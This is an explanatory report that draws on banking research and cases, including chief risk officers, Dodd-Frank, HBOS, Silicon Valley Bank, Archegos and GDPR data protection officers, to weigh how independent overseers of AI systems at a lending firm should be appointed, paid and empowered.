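In the basic scheme that Cole and colleagues used for comparison, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the customer repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for turning an application down. If p is the chance of repayment, an officer who cares only about money should approve when 20p is greater than 10, so when repayment is more likely than not. If she earns 20 rupees for every approval whatever happens, she should approve everything and read nothing. Now suppose, to take an invented figure, that each default costs her 20 rupees. She should then approve only if

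20p − 20(1 − p) > 10

which means that p must be above 75%. She also has more reason to read the file, because a mistake now costs her money.

Loan officers read more of each file under a scheme that rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones. When reading was free, they read about 0.4 more sections, from an average of about five. When each extra section cost them 3 rupees, they read between 0.8 and 1.2 more, from an average of about four. They caught more bad loans and turned away only slightly more business. Compared with the basic scheme, profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the size of a typical loan, while pay for volume reduced it by up to 5%. Even officers paid for volume rejected some loans, so they evidently cared about something besides the money, perhaps their reputation.

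However, a stake had less effect when the consequences came late. When the researchers paid the officers three months after the session instead of straight away, the officers put 5% to 14% less effort into screening. Harm from an AI system may take much longer than three months to affect the system's owner.

In some sessions, the researchers gave each officer 200 rupees (about $4.50) at the start, which she could lose by approving bad loans. Cole and colleagues compare this to giving her a share in the loan. It made officers more careful and more conservative, but improved profits only moderately. This is the closest these studies of loan officers come to testing ownership, but it only loosely resembles ownership because a real owner can lose her savings.

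The results from New England and the European bank are therefore evidence against paying an overseer by volume. They apply to an owner only to the extent that her position is like those officers'. If the head of the lending firm sells her loans on and keeps the fee, her position is very similar. If she keeps the loans, she pays for defaults, and the nineteenth-century bankers who faced more personal liability are a better guide to how she will lend.

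The laboratory bias is harder for an owner to escape, because it came from taking a side and appeared even in people with nothing to gain. An owner who has spent two years building a lending business around an AI system has certainly taken a side. She will probably read its test results more thoroughly and more generously than a salaried officer would. None of these experiments measured both effects in the same person, so they don't show which is larger. They suggest that she should write down what would count as a failure before she sees the results, and ask someone else to argue that the system has failed.

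## Do independent risk officers make banks safer?

An owner who has taken a side needs someone else to argue against her, and large banks have permanent staff to do that. The New England bank's risk managers were right to advise against its bonus scheme, but one case doesn't show that risk managers usually make banks safer. Studies comparing many banks have found conflicting results. Banks that gave their chief risk officer (CRO) high rank and pay lost less on their worst days. But banks that appointed a CRO because a law required it became no safer, and in the years around the 2008 crisis, banks with a CRO used the riskiest derivatives more.

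### Rank, pay and the worst days of the year

The main evidence in favour of risk officers comes from 72 large, publicly traded American bank groups, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, went through the groups' filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six facts about each group in each year:

| Measure | Average over all banks and years |
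|---|---|
| The bank has a CRO or an equivalent | 80.6% |
| The CRO is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The CRO's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
| The risk committee met more often than the average committee that year | 43.9% |

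They combined the six measures into an index using principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to decide for themselves whether a CRO's pay matters more than the number of committee meetings. A bank scores high if its CRO is senior and well paid and its risk committee is experienced and meets often.

They measured danger by tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. For each year, they averaged the fall in the bank's share price over the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days. The average fall was typically 4.7%.

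Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared different banks, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the difference was 13.2%. These differences are relative to the average fall of 4.7% on a bad day, which would shrink to 4.4% or 4.1%. For a bank whose shares are worth $10 billion, the average loss on a bad day would be $25 million or $62 million smaller.

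The pattern also held in the crisis. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. Their profits relative to assets were almost 90% higher, though Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution because the figure is so large. They could not establish how stronger risk managers had protected these banks. The link between a higher index and holding fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis faded once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of them.

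Ellul and Yerramilli cite a similar result for mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues (2009). Fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted when its risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. Defaults are a more direct measure of careless lending than share prices. However, Ellul and Yerramilli elsewhere describe the same work as measuring the chief financial officer's power, so it isn't clear which officer's standing mattered.

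The index also measures the CRO's standing better than it measures independence. None of the six facts shows whom the CRO reports to, who can dismiss them, or whether their bonus grows with the bank's lending. A CRO among the five best-paid executives may have a large financial stake in the bank's profits. These results are good evidence for giving an overseer high rank, but only indirect evidence for separating the overseer from profit.

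It is also unclear which part of the index accounts for these results. When Ellul and Yerramilli split it in two, better oversight by the board's committee was associated with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk in the crisis, while higher relative pay for the CRO was associated with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither part was significantly associated with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time.

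### Cautious banks or effective officers?

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful CRO and turn down risky business, and the CRO would then get credit for caution that was already there. Banks' response to the Russian financial crisis of 1998 suggests that this happens. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Some banks seem to have kept taking large risks, with weak risk officers, even after a bad experience.

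Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for lasting differences between banks, but not for changes in a bank's attitude to risk. If a new chief executive cuts risky lending and promotes the CRO in the same year, tail risk will fall whatever the CRO does. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from what other banks of similar size had done between 1998 and 2000. A bank whose peers were all promoting their risk officers probably felt some pressure to follow, whatever its own plans. A higher predicted index was also associated with lower tail risk from 2001 onwards.

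This works only if whatever influenced the peers affected the bank solely through its risk management. That may not hold, because a 1999 law that lifted some limits on what banks could do may have affected banks of different sizes differently. The researchers conclude only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot be the whole explanation.

Losses can also lead banks to appoint risk officers. According to *Everyone loves a chief risk officer*, JP Morgan Chase and Citigroup both named new CROs after their subprime losses. Someone who looked only at recent CRO hires might conclude that risk officers cause losses. Ellul and Yerramilli avoided the crudest form of this mistake by measuring the index before the losses.

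### When the law required a risk officer

A better test would give some banks a risk officer for reasons unrelated to their own plans. The United States came close to such a test after the Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010 in response to the crisis. The Act and its implementing rules required publicly traded bank groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. They had until 2015 to comply.

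*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Many already had the risk committee or chief risk officer (CRO) that the new rules required. Of the 52 banks above the $10 billion threshold, 38 already had a risk committee in 2010 and 14 had to create one. Of the 23 above $50 billion, 19 already had a CRO and four had to appoint one.

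The researchers checked whether risk fell more at the banks that had to change than at those that had already complied. Both groups went through the same recovery and faced other new rules, such as stress tests. If the recovery and the other rules affected both groups equally, any difference in how much their risk fell should come from the new committee or officer.

Risk, which they measured mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, fell a great deal in both groups. Creating a committee made no significant difference. At the four banks that had to appoint a CRO, risk fell less than at the others, and the difference was equal to 23% of the typical level of risk. Four banks are too few to prove that compulsory risk officers are dangerous, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

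Those two years also make the main comparison hard to trust, because risk rose further in the crisis at the banks that already had committees and CROs. If, for example, the average daily price movement fell from 4% to 2% at those banks and from 3% to 1.8% at the banks that had to change, the second group would have improved by less (1.2 percentage points against 2), but it would also have had less to recover from. The new committees at the banks that had to change could therefore have reduced risk without the comparison showing it.

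The sample of 14 banks is also small. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a sizeable rise in their index was associated with tail risk between 5% and 13% lower. If a new committee had an effect of that size, researchers could easily miss it in so few banks at a time when risk was falling everywhere. The result is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold, using those with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. A bank with $9 billion should resemble one with $11 billion in most respects except its legal duties. They again found no significant difference. They could not make this comparison for CROs because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold. In a 2022 revision, they reached the same conclusion about committees and called the evidence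 that CROs increase risk "weak", according to LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023).

Even a perfect comparison of banks at $10 billion would reveal little about small banks, or about a bank a hundred times larger, where nobody can follow every trading desk without specialists. Only 54% of banks have a CRO, according to the 2026 survey in Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer*, and some of the rest are too small to afford one and give the work to other staff. All the statistical studies described here cover large banks.

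### Titles and real power

The studies conflict partly because they define "risk officer" differently. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked for an executive with the word "risk" in their title. A bank that renamed its chief credit officer "chief credit risk officer" in 2013 would appear in their data as having appointed a CRO, even if the same person kept doing the same job. Ellul and Yerramilli accepted equivalent posts under other names, and by their count every bank in the sample had a CRO by 2008. Most of the variation in their index in the crisis years must then have come from the CRO's rank and pay and the quality of the committee.

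Both results could therefore be right, if a CRO's title does little and the CRO's standing does more. In the period that Ellul and Yerramilli studied, banks had a CRO four times out of five but paid the CRO as a top-five executive only one time in five, so many CROs may have had the title but little standing. If a law required the lending firm to have an AI risk officer, its head could give the title to her deputy, who would still answer to her, and anyone reading the firm's filings would record a new overseer.

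Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have created a risk committee or a CRO without giving either any power, but they also doubt that supervisors would have allowed this. They found that the average number of times a bank used the word "risk" in its yearly report to investors rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, although the increase was no greater at banks that had to change. They could not tell from public filings whether a CRO had the right experience, or actually reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee as the rules required.

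Banks that chose to have a risk officer may also differ from banks that were required to have one. LeBow College of Business reports one explanation for the 2022 results, that the banks with the most to gain from these arrangements already had them before the Act. The 14 banks without a committee in 2010 may have been simple enough for the full board to oversee their loans. If so, forcing them to add one was a poor test of what a committee does at a complicated bank.

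But setting up a risk committee voluntarily isn't enough either. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Hines and Peters (2015) studied financial institutions that did so between 1994 and 2008 and judged the effect largely symbolic. Aebi and colleagues found that having a committee made no difference to bank share performance in 2007 and 2008. The evidence for high standing is therefore stronger than the evidence for voluntary adoption, though nobody has yet run an experiment on either.

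Lower risk may also not be the right thing to look for. Stulz and his co-authors have a theory of why risk committees can be valuable to shareholders even when they don't reduce risk. As the theory predicts, many large and complex banks set one up before the law required it, and on average a new committee did not lower a bank's risk. A bank that understands its risks better may drop unprofitable ones and take on more profitable ones. Similarly, a lender with a good AI overseer might discover that its system assesses seasonal workers well and start lending to more of them, so its total losses might not fall.

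This is more reassuring for shareholders than for depositors, taxpayers or wrongly refused applicants. An overseer whose job is to get the best return for each unit of risk can do that job very well while the firm does more harm than before.

### Risk officers who promoted risk

The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin think this happened at American banks before 2008. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), they tried to explain why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared just when regulators were trying to restrain them and many banks were appointing CROs. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's ability to repay.

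A University of Toronto study of the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 found that banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, such as credit derivatives and swaps that banks arrange privately with each other. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. A general expansion in trading probably doesn't explain this difference, because it would have increased the use of both groups.

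The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that risk officers had come to see their job as helping to raise profits. Banks had built up their risk departments in the turbulent 1980s, but the departments lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when disaster seemed remote. Risk managers responded by telling banks they could raise profits, and promised to maximise "risk-adjusted returns". Pernell told Newswise that they came to see a bank's safety margin as something that "didn't serve shareholders", and that they promoted derivatives as a way to take as much risk as the limits allowed. In response to the scandals of the early 2000s, banks made these risk managers executives, which gave power to people who already favoured derivatives.

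*Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes banks where chief risk officers saw themselves as partners of the business. Some wanted an expert voice in important decisions, while others wanted to build risk measurement into how the bank judged performance. Neither ambition is improper, and an overseer whom nobody consults can't prevent much. But an officer who gains influence by helping deals go through has a reason to keep helping, even on a fixed salary. An AI overseer who has to justify a budget every year could face the same pressure to show how many products the team has helped launch.

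The other explanation is that appointing a CRO may have led managers on the trading desks to police their own behaviour less, because somebody senior was now in charge of risk. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest this and call it "organizational licensing", by analogy with the moral licensing of advisers who disclose a conflict of interest.

This could cancel out a competent officer's work. Suppose the traders' own managers stop 50 of every 100 reckless trades. After the bank appoints a CRO, these managers relax and stop only 20, which leaves 80 for the CRO. The CRO must stop 30 of those, or 37.5%, to keep the number that go through at 50. A CRO who stops a quarter of them can prove that 20 reckless trades were prevented, but 60 now go through. At the lending firm, the loan officers might likewise stop questioning the AI system's decisions once they hear that an overseer is checking them.

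It is unclear how much of the rise in derivatives CROs caused. The University of Toronto gives the example of JP Morgan, whose credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008. But holdings were growing rapidly across the industry, so growth at one bank is very weak evidence that CROs caused the rise. Banks that planned to expand in derivatives may also have hired a CRO to help them do so safely. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management, which is consistent with this explanation.

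A bank can hold more derivatives without being in more danger, since it can use a swap to protect itself against a rise in interest rates. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with more derivatives trading had, if anything, very slightly lower tail risk. Many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but got into much less trouble. Pernell told the University of Toronto that this was a puzzle, and wondered whether Canadian risk officers had a different agenda or whether chief executives and investors there had controlled them better.

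Both explanations are therefore plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly circumstantial. They matter for AI oversight because neither requires anyone to be corrupt or badly paid. An independent officer could fail because they want to be useful, as in the first explanation, or because colleagues trust them too much, as in the second.

### Chief executives who chair their own boards

None of these studies covers a person who both runs a business and oversees it. The nearest equivalent at a large bank is a chief executive who also chairs the board, and so leads the board's supervision of their own performance.

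Gontarek and Belghitar (2020), in *CEO chairman controversy*, studied the 140 largest American bank groups from 2012 to 2017. In about half of the yearly records, one person was both chief executive and chair. On average, 0.87% of a bank's loans had gone bad. Adjusted for size, funding and several other differences, the share was 0.18 percentage points higher at banks that combined the two posts, about a fifth of the average. These banks also held somewhat more capital, which gave them more protection against the extra losses.

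A board might combine the posts because the bank is in trouble and needs firm leadership. Gontarek and Belghitar therefore looked at who had held both posts at the start of 2008, years before the loans in question went bad, and found a similar link. They also used the chief executive's age to predict whether one person would hold both posts, and estimated an effect of 0.95 percentage points. That is more than the average bank's total rate of bad loans, which suggests that age is related to lending in other ways and that this estimate is too high.

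Combining the posts seems to matter less at banks that are closely supervised. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, banks considered important to the whole financial system faced stricter supervision and stress tests. Combined posts were more common at these banks than at the others (80% against 44%), but Gontarek and Belghitar found no significant link there between combined posts and bad loans. At the less closely supervised banks, combined posts were associated with a difference in bad loans of 0.29 percentage points. They conclude that outside monitoring can substitute for a separate chair. However, the closely supervised banks were also the largest, so something else about large banks could explain the result, such as bigger risk departments or a different mix of borrowers.

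They also found some evidence in favour of owners. Banks had fewer bad loans when the chief executive held more of the bank's shares, measured in dollars. A holding twice as large went with a bad-loan rate about 0.08 percentage points lower. Taken at face value, this estimate and the one for the combined role imply that a chief executive who also chaired the board would need a holding about four and a half times as large to offset the extra bad loans. This calculation is rough, and a chief executive who expects trouble may choose to hold fewer shares. The result is also hard to reconcile with Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found no benefit from large stakes in 2008. The later study covers calmer years, when a chief executive who took care over ordinary loans was more likely to be rewarded for it.

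Older research on combining the posts of chief executive and chair has produced mixed results. Gontarek and Belghitar cite Lu and Boateng, who also found more bad loans at British banks that combined the two. Another study they cite, by Mollah and Liljeblom, found that banks with powerful chief executives had better loans and better results during the sovereign debt crisis that followed the 2008 crash. Byrd and colleagues found that, among 130 American savings institutions in the 1980s, those with separate posts were more likely to fail.

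One way to reconcile these results is that a single leader can act faster in an emergency, while a separate chair is more useful in quiet years, when bad loans build up slowly and nobody feels any urgency about them. That would fit the years Gontarek and Belghitar studied, which included no banking crisis. It would also suggest that the head of the lending firm might be quick to halt an AI system that had plainly failed, but slow to notice one that was gradually getting worse. Alternatively, banks may bring in a separate chair after they start to fail, in which case the trouble led to the separation.

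A chief executive who chairs the board still answers to other directors, and usually has a CRO and internal auditors. The head of a five-person lending firm has none of these, and supervisors rarely visit her. She resembles the chief executives of the less closely supervised banks, where combining the two roles was associated with the most bad loans, though she probably has a much larger share of her own wealth at stake than they did.

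## Reporting lines, pay and dismissal

A bank can give its chief risk officer (CRO) high rank and a large salary and still let the chief executive dismiss them after an argument. How freely the officer can object also depends on who chose them, who judges their work, whom they can turn to when the chief executive won't listen, and whether they can stop a deal or only advise against it. The best statistical evidence on these points concerns the reporting line.

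### Risk officers who answer to the board

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) asked whether American banks did better in the 2008 crisis if their chief risk officer (CRO) answered to the board. They recorded each bank's arrangements in 2006, then measured its share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Their full sample had 372 banks, but the smaller ones rarely published enough detail about their risk managers, so the results on reporting lines come from 85 larger banks, with median assets of about $10 billion.

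At seven of the 85 banks the CRO reported directly to the board, and at six to the chief executive. The other 72 had neither arrangement. At most banks of that period, a less senior head of risk reported to the finance director. Shares in the average bank among the 85 fell by 26%. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for size, capital, funding and other differences, and compared the two small groups with the 72:

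| CRO reported to | Number of banks | Share return | Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 9.5 percentage points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower | 16.6 percentage points lower |

These differences are statistically significant, but with only seven banks in the group, one can change the average a great deal. If one bank's shares had become worthless instead of holding their value, the group's average return would have been 14 points lower, more than half of the estimated advantage. The advantage is also suspiciously large. It nearly equals the average bank's entire loss, and a reporting line alone could hardly have prevented almost all of that loss.

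It is also odd that the six banks did worse than the 72. If only independence mattered, a CRO who reports to the chief executive should still be more useful than a junior head of risk who reports to the finance director. Something else about the six banks may have caused their losses.

A board's caution could also explain both the reporting line and the smaller losses, just as it could for a CRO's rank and pay. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such explanations, but they made one useful check. Banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again ten years later, so the researchers adjusted for each bank's 1998 returns. Among the 75 banks old enough to have 1998 returns, reporting to the board was still associated with returns 29 points higher. One of the three researchers worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, which doesn't discredit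 the figures but gave him an interest in concluding that risk officers deserve more power.

Other signs of status mattered less. Having the CRO among the top executives made no detectable difference to share returns. Risk committees seemed to help only if they met often. In the main estimate, having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with returns about 5 points higher, so the two differences cancelled out at between six and seven meetings a year. The average committee met about four times. Only about 20 of the banks had a risk committee, so these figures are as fragile as those on reporting lines.

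### Dismissals and empty posts

Aebi and colleagues expect a strict risk officer to hold a bank's returns below its rivals' in good years, when the bank's leaders can also most easily persuade themselves that they don't need one. In one such year, 2004, James Crosby, chief executive of the British bank HBOS, dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk. HBOS needed a rescue four years later. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast, and that his replacement was a sales manager with no experience of risk management.

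The reason for the dismissal is disputed. KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, investigated and did not accept that Moore had lost his job for challenging the business too hard. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that HBOS's risk staff in general had too little standing compared with its lending divisions. Whatever Crosby's motive was, anyone who took Moore's job afterwards could see that Crosby ran the business Moore was criticising and had the power to remove him.

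Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, may have had a better reason to remove its CRO, Laura Izurieta. Management had concerns about her experience and qualifications, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank's mistake was to leave the post empty. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that she stepped down on 29 April 2022 and moved to an advisory role, where she helped look for her replacement. Her successor started in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023).

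The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. During 2022, its unrealised losses on those bonds grew from about $1.6 billion to $17.7 billion, more than its entire capital of $15.5 billion. It failed in March 2023, a week after disclosing the details of Izurieta's departure in a filing to shareholders. The Basel Committee recommends that banks announce such departures publicly. These announcements give outsiders a chance to ask who is doing the job.

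Having a CRO might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had broken its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it did have a CRO. In April 2022, the month Izurieta stepped down, the bank responded to one breach by changing the assumptions in its model, which left the actual risk unchanged. Senior managers had little reason to object, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk.

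Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review* quotes supervisors who found that the board's risk and audit committees also depended heavily on the chief executive to assess how well the CRO and the chief auditor were performing. A CRO can therefore formally report to the board while the chief executive in effect decides whether they get a raise. Directors who want to avoid this need their own evidence about the CRO's work, for example from private meetings and the opinions of internal auditors and supervisors.

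Federal Reserve staff wrote that review, so they had to judge their colleagues' supervision of the bank as well as the bank itself. They criticised the supervision, but the central bank has since hired an outside firm, Starling, to examine the failure again, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*.

When a risk officer leaves, someone has to fill in. At JPMorgan, the chief executive once served as interim risk officer, which put the bank's risk staff under the person whose decisions they were supposed to check. This may do no harm for a few quiet months, but officers often leave after a dispute or a loss, when a bank most needs someone independent. A firm that uses AI could avoid the problem by naming a deputy overseer in advance and agreeing not to expand the system's use while the post is empty.

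### Independent staff who gave way

Credit Suisse had risk staff throughout its dealings with Archegos, a firm that invested the personal fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. The bank still lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted in March 2021. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, uses more than 80 interviews to describe how this happened.

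Archegos used contracts with the bank to bet on shares, in effect with borrowed money. The bank asked for a deposit, called margin, to cover its losses if Archegos could not pay. In 2019 the bank cut the standard deposit on these contracts from about 20% of their value to 7.5%, because Archegos asked it to and it wanted to keep Archegos as a client.

Two groups at the bank monitored the risk from Archegos. One was part of the business unit that earned money from Archegos, and from 2020 a former salesman who had handled the Archegos account led the group. The other was a credit risk department, independent of the business, which set limits on how much the bank could lose. By August 2020, the bank's potential exposure to Archegos was almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million.

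The independent department knew this and gave way repeatedly:

- The business asked it to stop testing Archegos against a "Severe Equity Crash" and to use a milder "Bad Week" instead. It agreed, and Archegos exceeded the limit under the milder test as well.
- Early in 2021 it lowered Archegos's credit rating, but also raised the exposure limit to $50 million. The bank's guidance allowed only $10 million for a client with that rating, so the investment bank's own CRO had to approve an exception.
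- In February it proposed asking Archegos for another $1 billion of margin. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million.
- Between 11 and 19 March, both groups approved payments of $2.4 billion back to Archegos. It defaulted a week later.

Some of the staff sincerely doubted the alarm because in January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and many of them no longer trusted the figure. But the crash tests gave the same warning. The analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor that a "salesperson learning the role" was running the risk team inside the business. More senior risk managers did not press the point.

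According to Credit Suisse, nobody committed fraud and the bank had controls. The directors who commissioned this work had an interest in that conclusion, since they were responsible for the structure and not for the daily decisions. Still, a bad reporting line does not easily explain what happened. The credit risk department was separate from the business but had come to share its fear of losing a client. The business could keep trading while it was over the department's limits, so every breach led to a negotiation.

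BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports that, after the Archegos losses, the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. It also set strict deadlines for correcting any breach of a limit. An AI overseer could give way in the same way if a system failed a safety test and the product team suggested an easier one. A deadline, or a rule that nobody may change the test until the system has passed it, would make this harder.

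### When the overseer has another job

A firm can protect an officer from dismissal and still give them a second job that undermines the first. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with this most directly. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on data protection law and monitors whether they comply. Under Article 38, the organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. They may have other duties, but the organisation must make sure that these do not create a conflict of interests.

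In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explained what counts as a conflict of interest. FC chaired the works council, which represents employees, at the German company where he worked. In 2015 he also became data protection officer for the company and several related firms. They removed him from that post in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, and later argued that the two roles were incompatible. He sued, because German law allowed a company to dismiss its data protection officer only for a serious reason.

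The CJEU held that a country may protect data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does, but not so strongly that a firm must keep one who lacks the necessary skills or has a conflict of interests. Job security is meant to protect the officer's independence, so it cannot justify keeping someone who isn't independent. The court held that a conflict exists if an officer's other duties would lead them to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data". National courts must apply this test case by case, taking account of how the organisation works. Germany's Federal Labour Court applied it later in 2023 and decided that the chair of a works council could not also be the data protection officer.

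A works council handles employees' data, so FC would have had to review decisions he had helped to make. This was a problem even though he did not stand to profit from either role.

Matheson's *Two hats many clashes* notes that national authorities had already applied similar reasoning. In 2020, Belgium's authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit department. All three are control functions, but the head of that department also decided how the department used personal data. In 2022, Berlin's authority fined an online retail group's subsidiary €525,000, having warned it the year before. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data on its behalf, so he was checking firms that he ran. Both authorities fined the company rather than the officer.

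Under this test, an AI overseer would fail if she also determined what the system is for and how the firm uses it. The head of the lending firm would fail because she decides that the system will approve loans, what data it will use and how good an applicant's score must be. A salaried product manager who made those choices would also fail, even with no shares or bonus. Part of this is already law, because the system processes applicants' personal data. If the firm has a data protection officer, the head cannot take the post herself, though she can hire an outsider under a service contract.

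However, the test can miss financial interests, because Article 38 refers to an officer's "tasks and duties" and owning shares is neither. A risk officer who had no say over the system but earned a bonus on every loan might pass, even though the bonus would give them a reason to overlook the system's faults. The test works well for identifying people who would review their own work, but a firm needs a separate rule on pay.

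The power to stop a system makes the test harder to apply. Data protection officers mostly avoid this problem because the GDPR gives them duties to inform, advise and monitor, but no power to halt a system. Under the EU AI Act, however, an overseer should be able to stop the system. Suppose the lender's overseer halts the lending system whenever more than 4% of new borrowers miss their first payment. Her rule influences how the firm uses the system, so if 4% turns out to be too lenient, she will have to judge a rule she set herself.

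A reasonable solution is to let the overseer reject a design or set outer limits, but not choose among the remaining designs, like a chief risk officer who can only veto loans. Someone else, such as the board or an outside reviewer, should periodically check the overseer's limits. The CJEU did not have to decide how much influence over methods is too much for an officer with a veto, so a firm relying on this solution would be extending the ruling.

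### How strong is the case for each safeguard?

The same five safeguards recur in the bank guidance, the bank failures and the data protection rules, but the evidence for them varies widely:

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the business appoints the overseer | The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors whom the plants did not choose were more truthful | Fairly strong for outside auditors, weak for employees |
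| The business does not control the overseer's pay | Experiments and bank data in which pay for volume distorted loan officers' judgement | Strong on what pay should reward, weak on who should set it |
| The business cannot dismiss the overseer | The disputed HBOS case and the GDPR's protections | Weak |
| The overseer has direct access to the board | Seven banks in the study by Aebi and colleagues | Suggestive |
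| The overseer can stop the system, not only advise | The model by Landier and colleagues, and the Credit Suisse case | Good in theory, little tested |

The strong evidence on pay comes from people who made loans, not from people who oversaw them. Overseers probably respond to the same incentives, and a firm can easily address this by leaving the system's revenue out of the overseer's bonus. The case of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that having the board set the bonus instead of the chief executive achieves little if directors simply ask the chief executive for his opinion.

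Evidence on how auditors are appointed is harder to apply to employees, because an employee may stay for a decade and depend less on whoever chose them than an auditor who wants to be hired again next year. A more specific danger, suggested by the cases, is that the business fills the post with one of its own salespeople. Moore said that HBOS did this, and Credit Suisse did it in the risk team that dealt with Archegos. Such a person may know the clients well, but has usually spent years learning to keep them happy.

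The evidence for protecting officers from dismissal is weak partly because the benefits are hard to observe. An officer who fears for their job may never raise an objection, so nobody needs to dismiss them. If a firm has never dismissed an officer, that may be because the officer is secure or because they are too afraid to object. The protection is still worth having, since it burdens a firm little while the officer is competent and, as the CJEU insisted, it need not protect one who isn't.

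Only direct access to the board has a statistical result specific to it, and that result comes from too few banks to be strong evidence. Access also helps only if the officer uses it. Nobody at Credit Suisse took the Archegos breaches to the board, and the bank's most senior executives first heard of the problem in the week Archegos defaulted.

The power to stop a system is most useful when it doesn't depend on the overseer's courage. At Credit Suisse, trading continued unless risk staff won the argument for limiting it. If the lender's system instead halted automatically when it crossed a limit, and restarted only with the overseer's consent, the product team would have to make the case for continuing. But loan officers got round the European bank's fixed cut-off by changing the data, so an automatic halt works only if the product team cannot alter the measurements that trigger it.

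## How far banking resembles AI oversight

Like banks, firms that use AI see gains before harms. But a bank's risk officer usually has better records of past failures than someone overseeing AI, fewer decisions to review, and evidence that doesn't come from what is being reviewed. Some of these differences favour one of the three views on who should oversee AI, and others weaken all three.

### Records of past losses

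Banks have recorded defaults for decades, so a risk officer who doubts a loan can compare it with thousands of similar ones. An AI overseer often has no such record. Many firms now use agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every way an agent might fail, because developers build agents to handle situations without step-by-step instructions. Testing agents thoroughly also costs more than most deployers can afford. Many techniques for monitoring AI are new, and researchers understand their limits poorly, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models.

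Rare failures also take a long time to show up. Suppose the lending firm's system decides 2,000 applications a month and approves half of them. If 5% of borrowers default, the firm sees about 50 defaults from each month's loans, and would soon notice if that number doubled. But to be 95% confident that the system makes a disastrous error less than once in 10,000 decisions, the head would need to see about 30,000 decisions without one. That would take 15 months, and the developer may well have changed the model by then.

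Wrongful refusals leave no record of a loss, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The firm could estimate how many it makes by lending to a small random sample of the people its system refuses, but it would have to pay for any defaults.

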